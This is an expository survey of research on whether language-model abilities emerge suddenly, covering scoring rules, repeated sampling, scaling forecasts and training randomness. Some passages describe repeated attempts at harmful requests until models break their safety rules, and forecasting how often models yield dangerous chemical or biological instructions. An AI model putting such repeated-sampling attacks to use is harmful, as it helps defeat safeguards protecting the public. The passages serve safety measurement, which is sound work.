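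Wei and colleagues rescored three generative tasks with every rule that BIG-Bench provided, and the jumps remained, even under BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit for overlap with a reference answer. Simulations in the Stanford paper's appendix largely resolve this objection. Scores under both rules drop sharply when the error rate per token rises only slightly, for example from 5% to 10%, so a rule that gives partial credit can still behave much like exact match. BLEU, in its usual form, takes the geometric mean of the match rates for runs of one, two, three and four words, which is zero if any of the four rates is zero. An answer in which every fourth word is wrong contains no matching run of four, so it scores zero.

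*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) provides a stronger counterexample. It measured performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), using a continuous score based on the log-probability of the answer. On both, performance stayed flat and then turned upwards, as it did under ordinary accuracy. Long answers can't explain this upturn because the questions were multiple-choice, and a threshold can't explain it because the score was continuous. Other researchers have linked such upturns to particular levels of pretraining loss.

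In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Alex Tamkin of Anthropic similarly said of the wider literature that some jumps remain even with continuous scores and one-step predictions. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University objected that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which scores will rise abruptly, or when. Even if the underlying curve is smooth, an ability is still unpredictable in practice if nobody can tell when it will appear.

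### When only the exact answer counts

Wei replied differently in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, arguing that users may not care about a smoother score even if one exists. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but neither is useful, and any system of partial credit would be arbitrary.

Koyejo and his co-authors took the opposite view of a similar sum, 100 + 278. According to Quanta Magazine, an answer of 376 seems much more accurate than −9.34. But token edit distance doesn't measure this closeness. If each digit is a token, 379 and 978 each have one wrong digit and get the same score, although 379 is off by 1 and 978 by 600.

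The right scoring rule depends on what the tester wants to know. Exact match is the right rule for judging whether a model can be trusted to do sums, and a model with a 3% success rate can't do them. But it matters a great deal whether today's model gets half of the digits right or none if the tester wants to know whether the next model might be able to do sums.

Barak accepts that many jumps disappear under another scoring rule, but he doesn't think all emergence is a mirage. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require every step in a sequence to go right. For these tasks, the sharp curve describes what the user gets. A forecaster could in principle measure each step separately and multiply the success rates, but Windows on Theory points out that people often don't know how to break a task into steps until someone has solved it. This is particularly likely for floor tasks.

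Wei wrote that a smooth substitute score would be "very significant" if researchers could use it to predict the score they care about, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of this for exact match or multiple choice.

### Multiple choice and the wrong options

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed each question through the calculation that produces an accuracy score to find the point at which predictability disappears. The paper covers five families of open models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

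The calculation has four stages:

1. The model gives the right option a log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of its probability among everything the model could have written next.
2. Exponentiating the log-likelihood gives the probability itself.
3. The tester discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one.
4. The model gets the point if the right option has the largest share.

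At each stage, the researchers measured the rank correlation between training compute and the score on each question across the models in a family. This correlation is 1 if every increase in compute raises the score. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. The second stage made no difference, because exponentiating numbers doesn't change their order. After the third stage, only about 40% of questions were above 0.75, and the fourth reduced the share further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

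The third stage hides progress because it takes the wrong options into account. Larger models usually give the right option a higher probability than smaller models do, but they often give wrong options a higher probability too. The following example, with invented numbers, shows what can happen on a single question.

| | Right option | Wrong option A | Wrong option B | Wrong option C | Right option's share | Result |
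|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 50% | Correct |
| Larger model | 10% | 15% | 3% | 2% | 33% | Wrong |

The model now gives the right option five times the probability it did before, but its answer has changed from correct to wrong. Someone who saw only the first column would have predicted an improvement.

Even a precise forecast of the probability a model gives the right option may not tell us whether it will answer correctly. A model that gives the right option 40% answers correctly if three wrong options get 20% each, but fails if one wrong option gets 50%. A correct answer is certain only when the right option gets more than 50%, because no other option can then have more.

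The Brier score can't fix this, because it also uses the rescaled shares. With several options, it adds up the squared error on each. In the example, it worsens from 0.34 for the smaller model to 0.71 for the larger. On the real benchmarks, switching from the right option's share to the Brier score had little or no effect on the correlations with compute. These correlations were higher than those for accuracy but far lower than those for log-likelihood.

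This qualifies the 2023 result but doesn't contradict it. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score had removed the sudden jumps in LaMDA's averages. But a score that changes gradually can still be hard to predict if it sometimes rises and sometimes falls as models grow.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these ups and downs don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because accuracy isn't a simple sum of probabilities. Moving some probability from wrong option A to wrong option B may change nothing, or it may lift B above the right answer. The score on each question depends on the most probable wrong option, which the average probability of wrong options doesn't reveal. A forecaster would therefore need a separate trend for every option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues did find that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, which gives some hope for forecasting.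 But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

### From a continuous score to the one that matters

When every model scores zero on a task, a continuous score can still reveal differences between them. If one model gets 30% of the tokens right and the next gets 55%, a forecaster has a trend to extend. The trend is most informative when the score measures something the correct answer requires, as when it counts the correct digits in a number. By contrast, a lower loss on a multiple-choice question may only mean that the model has become less confident.

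Predicting when scores will start to rise is harder, because exact-match scoring magnifies small errors in the forecast. Suppose a task needs 20 correct tokens, and a forecaster expects the next model to reach a per-token accuracy of 95%, give or take two points. The formula then predicts a success rate of 36%, with a range of 23% to 54%. That range doesn't account for any error in the formula itself.

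Since Wei's reply, researchers have become better at predicting accuracy, mostly for tasks that have already left the floor. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They found that accuracy Q, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero, followed

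−ln Q = A/C^α

where C is training compute, and A and α are positive constants for each benchmark. This has the same form as the exact-match formula in the Stanford argument, where −ln of the success rate is L times a loss that falls as a power law. The fitted curves predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of about two percentage points.

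The Apple researchers got better results by predicting accuracy directly from compute than by predicting a continuous score and converting it to accuracy, because each step added error. However, they fitted the curves only to models that scored at least five points above chance, since results nearer to chance were too noisy. The method therefore cannot predict progress on a task until some models have reached that threshold.

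How closely a continuous score tracks accuracy also depends on the task. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) describes tests of whether language models can predict people's answers to surveys and their choices in psychology experiments. Loss explained more than 40% of the variation in accuracy for 16 of 17 regions in the survey data but only 15 of 24 psychology experiments, even though the researchers had adjusted the tasks and prompts to make loss track accuracy. A forecaster can't check this relationship on a floor task, because accuracy doesn't vary there.

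A more promising approach is to measure how well a model predicts an expert's solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) feed a worked solution through a model and record, at each token, how much probability the model gave to what the expert wrote next and how uncertain the model was. The model doesn't have to produce an answer, so it gets a meaningful score even if it would fail every question.

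Researchers ranked 18 models on six difficult benchmarks in science, mathematics, programming and professional knowledge. Ordinary loss on web text had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with the models' accuracy. A weighted combination of the measures based on expert solutions reached 0.81 on benchmarks that the researchers had not used to choose the weights. In a separate test, these measures predicted accuracy later in training, across an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

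Two difficulties remain for floor tasks. The weights came from benchmarks where the models' accuracy differed, so they may not suit a task that no model can do. The model also sees the expert's correct work up to each point, whereas in a real attempt it has to build on its own work. This difference greatly changed the estimate for the program-editing task of Højmark and colleagues.

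## Measuring success rates too small for ordinary tests

Testers who distrust partial credit can keep scoring by exact match and give the model many more attempts. A model that succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly score zero in 100 attempts, but it will succeed about ten times in 100,000. This measures the rate of complete successes directly, so testers don't have to estimate it from partial credit.

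### Sampling until the model passes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, turned this idea into a procedure called PassUntil. The tester chooses a number of successes, r, and has the model attempt the same question repeatedly, checking each answer, until it succeeds r times. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. For example, a model that needs 20,000 attempts for two successes has an estimated success rate of 0.01%. The score for a whole task is the average of these estimates over its questions.

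The stopping rule saves attempts on easy questions. With r = 2, a question that the model gets right half the time takes about four attempts. The "infinite resolution" in the paper's title would require unlimited attempts, but Hu and colleagues stopped at 100,000 per question, or 10,000 for programming problems. A model with a true success rate of 1 in 100,000 on a question would still have a 37% chance of failing all 100,000 attempts.

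To save computing, sampling stops after r successes, with r set to 1 or 2. If this takes K attempts, the maximum likelihood estimate of the success rate (the rate that makes the observed result most probable) is r/K. With so few successes, this estimate is too high on average. If the true rate is 1% and r is 1, it averages about 4.7%, because an early lucky success gives a very high estimate. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead removes this bias but requires at least two successes.

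### A straight line after two logarithms

Hu and colleagues also derived a formula for how the success rate should grow with model size. They began with the loss on each token of the correct answer, which they assumed falls as a power law, and added three simplifying assumptions:

- One way of writing the correct answer accounts for nearly all of the model's successes.
- A good enough model would have no loss left on that answer.
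- The loss on every token falls at the same rate, α, as the number of parameters, N, grows.

The loss on token i is then cᵢN^(−α). As in the earlier formula for exact match, the success rate, P, is e raised to minus the total loss:

P = e^(−cN^(−α))

Here c is the sum of the cᵢ. Taking logarithms once gives −ln P = cN^(−α), and taking them again gives

ln(−ln P) = ln c − α ln N

If the formula holds, a plot of ln(−ln P) against ln N is a straight line with slope −α. The table shows an invented example with α = 0.3, so making a model ten times larger halves −ln P, which means the new success rate is the square root of the old one.

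| Relative size | Success rate | −ln P | ln(−ln P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 11.5 | 2.44 |
| 10 | 0.32% | 5.8 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 5.6% | 2.9 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 24% | 1.4 | 0.36 |

The last column falls by about 0.69 at every step, even though the success rate seems to rise suddenly. A forecaster who could measure the first two rates accurately could use this steady decline to predict the other two.

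### Predicting the largest model

To test the formula, Hu and colleagues trained seven models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters on code, and another seven on a mixture of code and other text. They used the six smaller models in each series to predict the largest model's score on three tasks. One was HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests. The other two, from BIG-Bench, were working out dates and naming a film from a string of emojis. Researchers had often cited the emoji task as an example of emergence.

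Some small models had success rates of only about 1 in 100,000, but the rates rose steadily with model size. On all three tasks, the plotted points lay close to a straight line.

| Task and training data | Real success rate | Prediction from one curve for the task | Prediction from a curve for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
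| Dates, mixture | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji films, mixture | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's best-known result is in the first row, where the question-by-question prediction was off by only 0.05% of the real value. The other three predictions of this kind were off by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%. Some of the accuracy was probably luck, because even 10,000 attempts at each of the 164 problems would leave a sampling error of around 0.2% of the score. The extrapolation was also short, because the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.5 times as much training compute.

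Fitting a separate curve to each question helped on three of the four rows because models begin to solve different questions at different sizes. On one HumanEval problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% in the smallest model to 80% in the model with 1.5 billion parameters. On another, it was zero in the three smallest models and only 0.8% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. For questions with too few successes to fit a curve, the researchers predicted the model's loss on a reference solution and converted it into a success rate, using the relationship between the two on easier questions. The 0.05% result therefore depended partly on a token-level score.

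### Tasks that accelerated

Hu and colleagues also tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model has to pick up an odd rule from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, the line bent downwards instead of staying straight, so the success rate grew faster than the formula predicts, a pattern the researchers call accelerated emergence. On the other three, one or both of the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 attempts per question.

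Accelerated emergence is a problem for forecasters because a line fitted to small models will underestimate large ones. Hu and colleagues proved that multi-step reasoning, which many researchers had suggested as a cause of emergence, would instead make the line overestimate large models if every step follows the formula. The steps that improve quickly soon stop mattering, and the step that improves most slowly limits the success of the whole chain.

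They hypothesize that a model contains several circuits, or internal mechanisms, that can each do the task, and that the best one determines the success rate. Suppose circuit A succeeds 0.03% of the time in a small model, and each tenfold increase in size cuts its −ln P by 20%. Circuit B almost never succeeds in the small model, where its −ln P is 16, but each tenfold increase cuts that value by 75%. After two such increases, A would succeed 0.6% of the time and B 37%. A forecaster who had tested only the small models would have measured A's success rate without detecting B.

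The evidence for this hypothesis is weak. A formula blending two circuits fitted the curves better than the original formula, but it has four adjustable constants instead of two, and each task had at most seven data points. Hu and colleagues describe their validation as superficial.

A mixture of easy and hard questions could also bend the line downwards, even if every question followed the formula. Suppose −ln P starts at 2 on a tenth of the questions and 20 on the rest, and halves on every question with each increase in model size. The average success rate then rises from 1.4% to 3.7%, 6.7%, 15% and 35%. The −ln of this average falls by about 20% in each of the first two steps but by 44% in the last. Hu and colleagues fitted one curve per task because they expected the questions within each task to be similarly difficult, but they did not rule out this explanation.

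### Why many attempts follow a power law

Differences in difficulty also determine how much a model gains from extra attempts. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems solved at least once. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57%. But on the programming problems, all eight Pythia models scored zero after 10,000 attempts.

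For most models and tasks, coverage after k attempts roughly followed the formula e^(ak^b), where a and b are fitted constants, so the negative log of coverage is a power law in k. The PassUntil formula has the same form, with parameters in place of attempts.

The power law is puzzling because the probability of failing all k attempts at a problem with success rate p is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traced the power law to the spread of success rates between problems. The table compares three invented benchmarks on which a model's average success rate is 50%.

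| Success rates on the problems | Unsolved after 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exactly 50% | 0.1% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Bunched near 0% and 100% | 18% | 6% | 1.8% |

After k attempts, most of the problems still unsolved have success rates below about 1/k. The number of such problems depends on the density of success rates near zero, meaning how many problems have each very low rate. If the density at rate p is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of problems with rates below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b). In the second row, b is 1, so ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many problems unsolved. In the third row, b is ½, so ten times as many attempts leave about a third as many. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues proved that a density of this kind always produces a power law in k and that, under mild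 conditions, a power law requires such a density.

The pattern held on 128 MATH problems and on 159 harmful requests that attackers had used to try to make models break their safety rules. The theory also explained an exception, Llama 3 8B, which complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts. Its curve fell faster than a power law because it had no group of requests with success rates near zero.

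*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) had earlier derived a power law for repeated attempts from a statistical model of memorisation.

### Forecasting coverage from fewer attempts

If the spread of success rates determines coverage, a tester can estimate that spread from a modest number of attempts and use it to calculate coverage for many more. With n attempts per problem, the tester can't measure individual rates below 1/n but still knows how many problems had no successes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues fitted a distribution that put the right share of problems in this group. On simulated data, this method estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the error of the usual method, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of coverage and k.

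Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found problems with both methods. The straight line often predicted coverage above 100%, partly because its data points all come from the same attempts and so aren't independent. The fitted distribution gave too much weight to very hard problems, so it predicted too little coverage at large k.

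Their alternative fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem. It also assigns each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, choosing the least-tried if there is a tie, because attempts on easy problems would reveal little about coverage at large k. In tests against records of 10,000 attempts per problem in mathematics, programming and attacks on safety rules, the new method came closest to the true coverage.

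For floor tasks, however, an important question is whether the model can succeed at all, and the beta distribution assumes that it can. The distribution excludes a success rate of exactly zero, so it implies that the model would eventually solve every problem. Kazdan and colleagues also could not check their predictions for problems with success rates below 1 in 10,000, because they had only 10,000 attempts per problem.

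Repeated attempts can also help predict the performance of larger models, as PassUntil did. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested this on Pythia models whose training compute varied by a factor of about 100,000. They fitted

−ln(coverage) = E + A/C^α

where C is training compute and E, A and α are constants for each number of attempts. On school mathematics problems, predictions for the largest model became reliable only when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of its compute. With 10,000 attempts per problem, it took models with about a thirtieth.

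The constant E, which the PassUntil formula assumes to be zero, sets a ceiling on coverage. E was about 2 for a single attempt, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the success rate above roughly 14%. It was close to zero for 100 or more attempts. The single-attempt ceiling can't be a property of the problems, because Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 84 of a sample of 128 problems from the same collection at least 75% of the time. The ceiling may instead reflect how the Pythia models were trained, or the curve may fit well only within the range of the data.

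### Extrapolating to rarer events

A developer may want to know whether a model will do something in a million conversations that it never did in a thousand tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses this by comparing different requests instead of repeating the same one. Each request has an elicitation probability, p, the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest p.

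The method converts each probability into an elicitation score, −ln(−ln p), which is the PassUntil scale with the sign reversed. It then plots the ten highest scores in the test set against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher, and fits a straight line to those points. Extending the line gives the score expected for the top request in a much larger set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, gives the reason to expect a straight line.

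Suppose that the top 1% of requests have probabilities of at least 1 in 100 million, and the top 0.1% have probabilities of at least 1 in 10,000. The value of −ln p at the second threshold is half its value at the first. If this trend continues, each further tenfold increase in the number of requests halves it again. The most dangerous of 10,000 requests would then have a probability of about 1%, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 10%. A test of 1,000 requests, with one response to each, would probably not have produced the behavior even once.

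Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). A simpler method, which assumed that all the scores followed a bell curve, was off by 2.4 orders (a factor of about 250). The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% when predicting 90,000 requests from 900. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

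The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The line underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, and the bell curve 72% of the time.

These tests mostly used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate from the token probabilities without sampling. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each request and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The forecasts had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude and were right 75% of the time about whether any request would have a probability above 50%.

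The ten points that determine the line can vary a lot from one test set to another. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers did, but attackers who adapt to the model may send different ones. It forecasts how the same model will behave when it is used more, so it can't show what the next model will be able to do.

### Lucky guesses and unreliable checkers

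Over 100,000 attempts, even very unlikely guesses start to succeed. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing is right once in 1,000 attempts, a far higher rate than those PassUntil is designed to measure. Hu and colleagues found this problem on the emoji task, where some film titles are common words such as "it". Large and small models did about equally well on these, so the researchers removed 9 of the original 50 questions.

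Guessing may also account for part of Pythia-160M's 57% coverage on MATH, since only the final answer counted. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind 105 correct answers from the much stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct on easier problems and found it sound in 96. That is good evidence about Llama on those problems, but little evidence about a tiny model that succeeds once in thousands of attempts.

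Guessing makes the method useless on multiple-choice questions. With four options, detecting a rise of 0.001 percentage points above the 25% chance level would take about 12 billion answers. Hu and colleagues therefore limited PassUntil to tasks where guessing scores zero.

Measuring rare successes also requires a very accurate checker. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, and the checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in 1,000. About 99% of the apparent successes will be false. Real checkers both accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs to fix, had tests that gave inconsistent results. Of the 122 competitive programming problems they could check, 35 had correct solutions that failed the tests. Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts on just one school mathematics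 problem, and the answer key for that problem was wrong.

Users may gain little from rare successes if they can't check which answers are correct. On MATH, raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once, from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when Brown and colleagues used standard methods to choose one answer per problem, such as taking the most common one, the share answered correctly rose from 40.5% to 41.4% at best.

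### The cost of long tasks

Measuring a success rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10% requires around 100 successes, and therefore about a million attempts. This is feasible for short answers but rarely for agents, which may take many steps to complete a task.

Brown and colleagues limited themselves to 250 attempts per bug on SWE-bench Lite to save money. At the prices they reported in 2024, one attempt cost 0.7 cents with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct and 17 cents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those prices, 10,000 attempts at one bug would have cost $72 with DeepSeek and $1,700 with Claude. Doing the same for all 300 bugs would have cost about $510,000 with Claude.

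Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of harmful sentences directly. Doing the same for correct answers would avoid most of the repeated sampling. But a programming problem has many correct solutions, and the probability of one reference solution may be a tiny part of the total probability of success. An agent's success also depends on how its environment responds to each action.

If one attempt at a long task takes eight hours, 10,000 attempts take more than nine years of running time, although a tester with enough computers can run many at once.

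## Whether ability itself arrives smoothly or suddenly

Better scoring rules and more attempts can remove jumps that come from measurement, but they don't settle whether ability itself can jump. The question is hard partly because researchers call a change "sudden" whether it happens as models get larger, as training goes on, or from one product release to the next.

### Three kinds of suddenness

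An ability appears suddenly across model sizes if a fully trained model can do a task that a slightly smaller one can't. It appears suddenly within a training run if the model goes from failing to succeeding over a short stretch of training, and between releases if a company's new system can do something its previous one couldn't.

Evidence that an ability appears suddenly during training doesn't establish that it appears suddenly as models get larger, or vice versa. If every model, even the smallest, learns a task in one abrupt step before its training ends, then all the finished models can do the task, and a plot of performance against size shows no jump. Conversely, the plot could show a jump because models above a certain size learn the task gradually while smaller ones never learn it.

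Scores can jump between releases even when ability rises steadily with training compute. If a success rate rises by 15 points with every doubling of compute, a company that releases a model after each doubling will show steady progress, while one that waits for four doublings may go from 10% to 70% in one release. Comparisons of model sizes that are far apart have the same problem. For example, PaLM rose above chance on Word in Context between 62 and 540 billion parameters, and there was no version in between to show how sharp the rise was.

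A new release also tends to combine a better base model with new data, more reinforcement learning and better tools, so even when a jump in ability is real, it is hard to tell which of these caused it.

### A threshold in pretraining loss

The best-known evidence that abilities have real onsets during training comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks.

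Scores on eight benchmarks, including trivia and reading comprehension, improved steadily from the start. Scores on the other four stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (Chinese exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Loss predicted scores better than size did. At the same loss, models of different sizes scored about the same. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on three trillion tokens, left the floor on the four benchmarks. Models with 6 billion parameters that saw at most 250 billion tokens did not, although they were four times as large. (The smaller model had used about three times as much compute.)

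A loss threshold can also produce an onset across model sizes. For a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with the number of parameters N roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size removes, and N₀ and α are constants. Suppose L∞ is 1.7 and the rest of the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size. A model with a loss of 2.7 would then need ten times as many parameters to reach 2.2. Every model smaller than that would score at chance, although loss had been falling smoothly all along.

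Du and colleagues checked whether the scoring rule had created the threshold. They rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability that the model gave to the right option, and again using the Brier score, where lower is better. The probability stayed flat, then began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only to 0.75, which is what a model earns by giving each of the four options 25%. A model that always puts 100% on option A scores 1.5, and it can halve that score by spreading its probability evenly, without learning anything about the questions.

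Du and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in the Stanford experiment in which LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score. If the Stanford researchers divided each score by the number of options, as Du and colleagues think they did, only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance. The smaller models would then have improved smoothly while still scoring worse than chance.

This is good evidence of a real onset on the two exam benchmarks. The evidence is weaker for the mathematics problems, because the researchers scored them only by exact match and could have missed very low success rates. The shared threshold is also less surprising than it sounds, because one of the four benchmarks is a translation of another and two are collections of exam questions. Once the loss fell below 2.2, scores rose gradually rather than jumping.

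The figure of 2.2 does not apply to other developers' models. Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If a model's total loss on a passage is 550 nats, its loss per token is 2.2 if the tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and 1.83 if it splits it into 300. Loss also depends on the text, and OpenAI's published losses are for its own code, so they can't be compared with 2.2.

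Du and colleagues suggest testing all models on one public text and adjusting for vocabulary size. That would make the losses comparable, but the threshold might still differ between models. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared models with the same architecture and tokenizer that were trained on three collections of text. The training data substantially affected how loss on general text related to loss on particular tasks. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, add that the link between pretraining loss and ability can break down completely on tasks unlike the training data.

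### Luck in the random seed

In most plots of ability against size, each point is a single training run. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models at each size. The runs differed only in their random seed, which determines a model's initial weights and the order of its training data.

In one task, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The researchers trained 200 models at each size. At many sizes, the runs split into those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs both mostly rose gradually. But the most common score jumped from low to high once successful runs outnumbered failures.

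A developer who trains one model per size could easily mistake this for a sudden change in what models can learn. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and the others zero, and that the chance of a successful run rises over five sizes from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises in equal steps from 9% to 81%. But a developer with one run per size has a 57% chance of seeing scores jump from zero to 90% and stay there, and the jump could come between any two neighboring sizes. In most of the remaining cases, the scores would go up and down. Zhao and colleagues found such differences between seeds on a counting task, where one seed gave a nearly straight line and another a sharp jump.

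There was also a real threshold, but at a smaller model size than most of the jumps. On the addition task, no run succeeded below a minimum size. A group of successful runs then appeared abruptly, at three layers when the researchers varied depth and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. On the counting task, models with a single layer never succeeded at any width. Most runs may still fail at a size where some succeed.

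The runs still formed two groups when the researchers scored each addition with a continuous measure, the model's largest loss on any token of the answer. Exact-match scoring therefore did not cause the split.

Zhao and colleagues could not train large language models from scratch many times, so they started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this with 80 random seeds for each mixture.

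With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more, where 25% is the chance level on MMLU. Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or higher. A model three times as large did so consistently with only 10%. The runs near zero had failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the groups differed most clearly in their ability to use that format, not in their knowledge of the subjects.

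A grammar experiment tested something closer to understanding. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main one. They were then tested on sentences where the two rules give different questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary and gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the wrong rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%. With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

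The chance that a run succeeds does not always rise with model size, either. On the counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the range of widths before rising again. It fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving as width increased.

These results are in tension with the finding that loss determines ability. Across the 80 Qwen runs, the distribution of ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak, while loss on MMLU split into clusters. Two models with almost the same overall loss may therefore differ greatly on one task near an onset. It is unknown whether luck matters as much in the largest models, because developers rarely repeat such expensive runs.

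### Why an ability might form quickly

Some skills are useless until all their parts work. Take the task of deciding whether a string of 20 binary digits contains an odd or an even number of ones. Someone who reads 19 digits and guesses the last is right half of the time, no more often than someone who reads none. If a model reads each digit correctly with probability q, independently of the others, its success rate is

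(1 + (2q − 1)²⁰)/2

| Accuracy on each digit | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 50.6% |
| 95% | 56% |
| 99% | 83% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

A model could make most of the progress toward reading the digits perfectly while its answers remained almost indistinguishable from guesses. Partial credit for the final answer would hardly help detect this progress, since the answer is a single word. A tester would have to measure how well the model reads individual digits.

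*RLVR landscapes for iterated multiplications can be benign* (2026), a theoretical study of reinforcement learning, analyses a simplified mathematical model of this odd-or-even task. When the calculation has many steps, the model has a first-order phase transition, an abrupt change like water freezing, between purely random solutions and correct ones.

Another proposed mechanism is the rapid formation of an internal circuit. The standard example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models form these heads during a distinct phase of training. If several tasks depend on the same circuit, performance on all of them could rise above chance at the same time. Hu and colleagues also used circuits to explain accelerated emergence, but they had not looked for circuits in their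 models.

Berti and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which researchers find a compact mechanism that develops in step with the ability and show that altering the mechanism changes the behaviour. They say most of the 137 emergent abilities on Wei's list have not been tested this way.

The third proposal is delayed generalisation, or grokking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a large model trained on a small set of examples first memorises them and does badly on new ones. If training continues long enough, the model may suddenly learn a general solution. Power and colleagues discovered this in 2022 on small algorithmic tasks such as modular addition (adding numbers on a clock face).

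It isn't clear whether grokking applies to ordinary pretraining. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that a language model usually sees most of its training text only once. Developers also test the model on tasks different from next-token prediction, so researchers can't simply compare scores on training examples and new examples of the same task. Du and colleagues address the first problem by suggesting that a model that still fits its training text poorly overall may already have fitted some patterns in it, such as addition.

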